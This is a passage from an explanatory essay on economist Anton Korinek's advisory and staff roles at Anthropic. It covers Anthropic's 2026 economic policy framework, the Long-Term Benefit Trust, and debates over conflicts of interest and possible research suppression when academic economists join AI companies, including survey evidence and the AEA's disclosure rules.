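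Anthropic's economic policy framework, published in June 2026, contains more of his earlier research. Its proposals for the US depend on how high unemployment rises (Anthropic, 2026). At around 5%, Anthropic proposes giving Americans investment accounts and insuring workers who lose a job against lower pay in their next one. At around 10%, it proposes extending unemployment benefits. Above historical peaks, it would look for new taxes and ways to redistribute income, though it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies." The candidates include consumption taxes and levies on AI use measured by tokens, compute or revenue.

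The framework cites three papers Korinek co-wrote. Anthropic uses his work with Donghyun Suh to illustrate a future in which output doubles but wages collapse, and his work with Lockwood to explain why a falling labor share would hurt tax revenue. It cites the third paper, with Joseph Stiglitz, in saying that if AI causes more disruption than the economy can adapt to, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage how quickly companies displace workers, as long as these measures apply to every company.

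Korinek's research with Stiglitz supports only part of this, because it concerns which tools people build more than how fast companies adopt them. In his Bank of England slides, Korinek justified steering technology by arguing that redistributing money is costly. Anthropic's framework shifts toward income support as disruption gets worse, which is broadly consistent with the two economists' finding that steering becomes less effective as labor's role declines.

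These citations show that the framework's writers used his research, but not that he recommended it to them, either on the council or as an employee. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the framework. Versions of all three papers existed before he joined the staff, and anyone working on the subject would probably have found them. The framework also cites Ioana Marinescu, another founding council member, on taxing the digital sector.

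In September McCrory said his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward assisting workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI Toward Augmenting Workers* (2026). "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he added. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who moderated the event, asked about an AI model that replaced his research assistant. McCrory answered that it would augment Furman and displace the assistant. A company trying to steer its products would have to decide which of those two effects matters more.

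This is very close to what Korinek has studied for years, and by then he was on the same team as McCrory and had just published a paper with him, so they very likely discussed it. But economists were writing about "directed technical change," the term McCrory uses for the idea, long before Anthropic existed, and the Crimson's article doesn't mention Korinek. If he did influence the project, he may well have done so as McCrory's colleague, after he had stopped being an unpaid outside adviser.

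## The dispute over economists who work with AI developers

Korinek was one of several prominent professors who went to work for AI companies in 2026. Anthropic also hired Chad Jones of Stanford, his coauthor on the scenarios paper, and Google hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago. OpenAI already had Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University as its chief economist. All four are on leave from their universities.

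Tiku interviewed supporters and critics of this trend for her July article. She names Korinek only to report facts, such as his earlier research on AI's possible economic benefits. Nobody she quotes mentions him. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organization studying AI's impact on workers, spoke about Anthropic's and Google's new hires as a group. The others discussed corporate research in general. None of them discussed the council, so applying their arguments to Korinek's time as an adviser takes some care.

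### What each kind of tie involves

| Tie to Anthropic | Pay | Access | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council seat | None, in Korinek's case | Contact with Anthropic's researchers, but no published right to its data | None |
| Staff job | Salary, possibly stock | Internal data and computing resources | None beyond the job itself |
| Seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Payment for time and service, no stock | Advises the board and company leaders on major decisions | A vote in choosing most of the board |

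Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair and Nobel laureate, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026. The trust is a small body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic said Bernanke would also contribute to its economic research, so he advises on some of the same work as the council. Unlike a council member, he also helps choose the company's directors. The trust elects four of the seven and can stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

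The trust's control was less complete in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie. The trust agreement is also secret. Even with all four seats filled, the trust would be a clumsy way to protect research, because replacing a director is a drastic response to one blocked paper.

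A staff job carries the largest financial stake. Tiku wrote that academics who join AI companies may receive stock options as well as better pay. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, reports suggested the company could be worth more than $2 trillion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Korinek does not seem to have said publicly whether he holds any stock. If he does, the taxes on AI that he studies could affect his own wealth.

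### Access to data and its limits

Besides money, these jobs offer data that outsiders can't get. Kinder told Tiku that lawmakers are reluctant to act on AI and jobs without more of this data. She is confident that the new hires will press their companies to release more, and she credited Anthropic for what it had already shared.

Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, thinks people expect too much from these records. When policymakers approached her at a summit in India that February, she told them they could learn some things from a worker's conversations with ChatGPT, but not whether an employer was about to replace an outsourced worker with an AI agent. To learn that, she said, you would have to watch the company "redesign its entire workflow."

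The Economic Index has the same weakness. But Mishkin's point supports collecting different data more than it counts against working at an AI company. An economist on staff is well placed to propose surveys or to ask business customers how they have reorganized their work, though those customers might not let anyone publish the answers.

Mishkin also said that AI companies sometimes dwell on a future in which every worker is automated and neglect other harms, such as worse working conditions. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios paper is open to this criticism because its main results concern output, wages and unemployment. Those results would not show the harm to a worker who keeps her job but spends the day correcting an AI model's mistakes.

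### Whether employers block research

Defenders of these jobs also argue that economists can influence what a company measures and publishes. Clark said in May that the Anthropic Institute's research helps "produce better data for the world," even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji has argued that his team helps policymakers act "while the window for making decisions is still open" by publishing quickly. Both men oversee the research they were defending, so their assurances are weak evidence on their own.

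Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that nobody would expect Exxon to let its employees write whatever they wanted about climate change. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He refused to name the companies, so nobody can check the claim or tell whether Anthropic is one of them. Carson chairs a political committee backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, so he has little motive to invent complaints about AI companies but a motive not to name Anthropic.

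Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees quit because OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace. Both articles summarize a WIRED investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources.

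Shortly after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects," according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. This is a reasonable aim for a company that can change its own product, but it is also a convenient reason to hold back a worrying paper until there is good news to publish with it.

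Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who worked at Microsoft, told Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, that tech companies often let top economists keep publishing to attract them. She was describing an earlier wave of hiring, though. It is easier for a company to give that freedom to an economist who designs auctions for its search engine than to one who estimates how many jobs its product will destroy.

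Anthropic published a scenario with unemployment near 12%, which counts against the idea that it suppresses all bad news. But a forecast of mass automation also implies that the product is extremely powerful. In July the company even ran an advertising campaign saying it "invites hard questions." A better test would be its willingness to publish a paper finding that Claude saves businesses less than they pay for it, or one tracing layoffs to a major customer's use of Claude.

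### Self-censorship and the loss of independent experts

Researchers may avoid subjects that are awkward for a company even if it never blocks a paper. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that the prospect of industry jobs can narrow what academics study and recommend. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on the floor had some idea of working for Anthropic one day. Casper has promised never to work for a Big Tech company, but he would accept AI companies' money through a third party because federal science funding has become so uncertain.

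Casper's evidence is an impression of one office floor, but economists have described a similar problem with company data. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking*, the lawyer Kate Conlow relays an argument by Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago. A company that shares its data usually keeps some right to stop publication. Researchers know this, so they choose subjects that are uncontroversial or likely to make the company look good, which can skew research without anyone falsifying a result.

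Conlow's main example is Uber, which paid economists hundreds of thousands of dollars for research while it was fighting regulation. Critics she cites say that one paper overstated drivers' earnings by using gross revenue and leaving out the cost of running a car. Yet Zingales called another Uber paper, on the value drivers place on flexible hours, credible and very well executed. A company can therefore get a flattering body of research, even if every paper in it is sound, by sharing data for some questions and not others.

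Established professors like Korinek need a company's data or a job offer less than new PhDs do. Kinder worries instead that the public would lose out if these new hires couldn't speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have people's trust.

Korinek has continued to speak publicly about AI. He helped organize the July statement "We Must Act Now," which 16 Nobel laureates signed, and he told Lichtenberg that "we are driving in the fog." Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI that month, as an independent expert, according to Anthropic. But Anthropic's own chief economist signed "We Must Act Now," so Korinek's role in it doesn't show whether he is free to disagree with his employer. He does not seem to have criticized the company publicly before or after it hired him.

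### How conflicts of interest affect trust

The people Tiku interviewed could only guess how much a tie to a company damages a researcher's credibility. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues tried to measure this in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025) by surveying leading academic economists, other academic economists, and a representative sample of 1,500 US adults in late 2023.

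Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings in random order and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, and said how it changed their trust. The researchers varied the details at random, telling some people, for example, that an author had received $10,000 and others that the author had received $1 million.

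Trust in the economics findings fell by 25% among leading economists, 29% among other economists and 34% among the public. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by only 44%. Barrios and colleagues see this small difference as a sign more of motivated reasoning, in which researchers sincerely come to believe what suits them, than of researchers selling their conclusions.

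Respondents reacted most strongly to control over data. A study's use of private data reduced trust by 20%, and a company's right to review the paper reduced it by 52%. Trust rose by 12% when the company had given up that right.

Barrios and colleagues also estimate that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less to readers than the same paper without one. This is more than the drop in trust after disclosure because readers already suspect some conflicts. As a simplified example, suppose a paper without a conflict is worth 100 and one with a conflict is worth 61. If 39% of papers have conflicts, the share the researchers found in the *American Economic Review*, a reader who can't tell them apart should value a typical paper at about 85. Learning of a conflict then lowers the value from 85 to 61, a drop of 28%, which matches the average drop they report.

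In the same calculation, economists with no conflicts of interest are worse off, because readers value their papers at 85 instead of 100. If more economists take jobs at AI companies, readers may start to discount research on AI and jobs even by people who have never worked for an AI company.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Respondents chose phrases, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as 20% less and "seriously" less as 50% less. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others responded, and they knew the survey was about conflicts of interest. Asking people to rate a paper again right after revealing a conflict may also lead them to lower their rating. In January 2026 the researchers added plans for a test that compares separate groups, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments.

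Barrios and colleagues also cite some evidence of actual bias, which lost trust alone doesn't prove. In medicine, industry-sponsored studies are 1.4 times more likely than others to report significant results that favor the sponsor. The gap is much wider in observational studies than in randomized trials, probably because observational studies leave researchers more choices. Papers by central bank researchers also report larger effects from quantitative easing, the large-scale bond buying that central banks use to stimulate the economy. These researchers' position is closer to Korinek's present one, since they were studying their employers' own policies. A model like his also leaves the researcher many choices, including how fast pay adjusts.

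Economists may also be poor judges of conflicts in their own field. When an author of a paper on financial trading had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists but by 36% among economists who study competition between companies. Economists who work closely with AI companies could easily underestimate how much those ties reduce other people's trust.

### The disclosure rules

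The American Economic Association, the main professional body for US economists, adopted disclosure rules for its journals in January 2012, according to its *American Economic Association Adopts Extensions to Principles for Author Disclosure* (2012). Conlow's 2024 claim that economics had no code of ethics and no rules requiring economists to disclose conflicts of interest was therefore wrong as stated.

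The AEA's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors to name any interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years. Access to data counts as support. They must also disclose paid or unpaid positions as an officer, director or board member of a relevant organization, and any outside party's right to review the paper before it circulates. If an author leaves something out, the journal can reverse its decision to accept the paper or, after publication, post a note about the violation.

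The AEA (2018) later adopted a Code of Professional Conduct that calls for disclosure of "real and perceived conflicts of interest." Any member can file a complaint against another under procedures that the AEA (2020) introduced two years later. The AEA's board can vote by a two-thirds majority to reprimand members or revoke their membership for a set period.

In a later article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago site, Conlow acknowledges the policy and the code but argues, more convincingly, that they are weak. Readers of AEA journals have to download a separate file to find an author's disclosures. An economist who loses AEA membership can keep working as an economist, whereas lawyers answer to courts and licensing bodies. The association only "urges" economists to follow its principles in op-eds, other journals and testimony to legislators, where policymakers are most likely to encounter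 their work. Only 2% of the economists Barrios and colleagues surveyed believed their profession discloses conflicts appropriately.

These rules do not clearly cover an unpaid council seat. Korinek was not an officer or director of Anthropic, and it is unclear whether "board member" covers what he called an advisory board. For uncertain cases, the AEA's *Disclosure Examples* suggest asking whether a reasonable person would be embarrassed if a journalist later discovered the tie. By that standard, he should have disclosed the seat in his working paper on taxing AI, although the AEA's journal rules don't apply to working papers.

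Korinek's job, by contrast, clearly requires disclosure, because his salary almost certainly exceeds the $10,000 threshold. The rule covers the previous three years, so he would have to keep disclosing the salary in AEA journals for some time after returning to Virginia.

### How the arguments apply to Korinek

Korinek took no fee for serving on the council, which may have helped his credibility. People in the survey distrusted even fairly small payments, though none of them judged an unpaid seat. The notice on his Brookings article probably helped his credibility with readers more, because it said that Anthropic had no right to review his recommendations, and respondents objected most to an outside party having that right.

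His scenarios paper is harder to defend on these grounds. He wrote it as an Anthropic employee, it uses the company's data, and one of the company's founders directed the project. The scenario explorer helps, because it lets skeptical readers check the results.

Neither working unpaid nor disclosing the seat addressed the other benefits of council membership. Members gained some prestige and contact with researchers at a leading AI company, and they became better known to a possible employer. Anthropic gained the use of their reputations. Disclosure can't do much about a member's hope for a job, because people rarely announce such hopes. Barrios and colleagues met this problem when they designed their survey. They told respondents that authors had disclosed nearly all of the conflicts, except that of an author who wanted a seat on a corporate board, because a disclosure statement admitting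 that would not have been believable.

Anthropic announced Korinek's hiring less than eleven months after it announced the council in April 2025, so a later job was a realistic prospect for at least one member. The timing doesn't show that he or Anthropic had a job in mind at the start, or that the possibility affected his advice. Few economists had worked on transformative AI for as long as he had, which would explain both the council seat and the job. Anthropic also hired Jones, even though he was not a founding member of the council.

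Kahn reported a similar move from the trust, whose members are supposed to be independent of management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left it in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic could require a waiting period between an independent role and a staff job, as many governments do for officials who join companies they once regulated. For Korinek, a wait of a year or two might have taken up most of the time he thinks economists have left to prepare.
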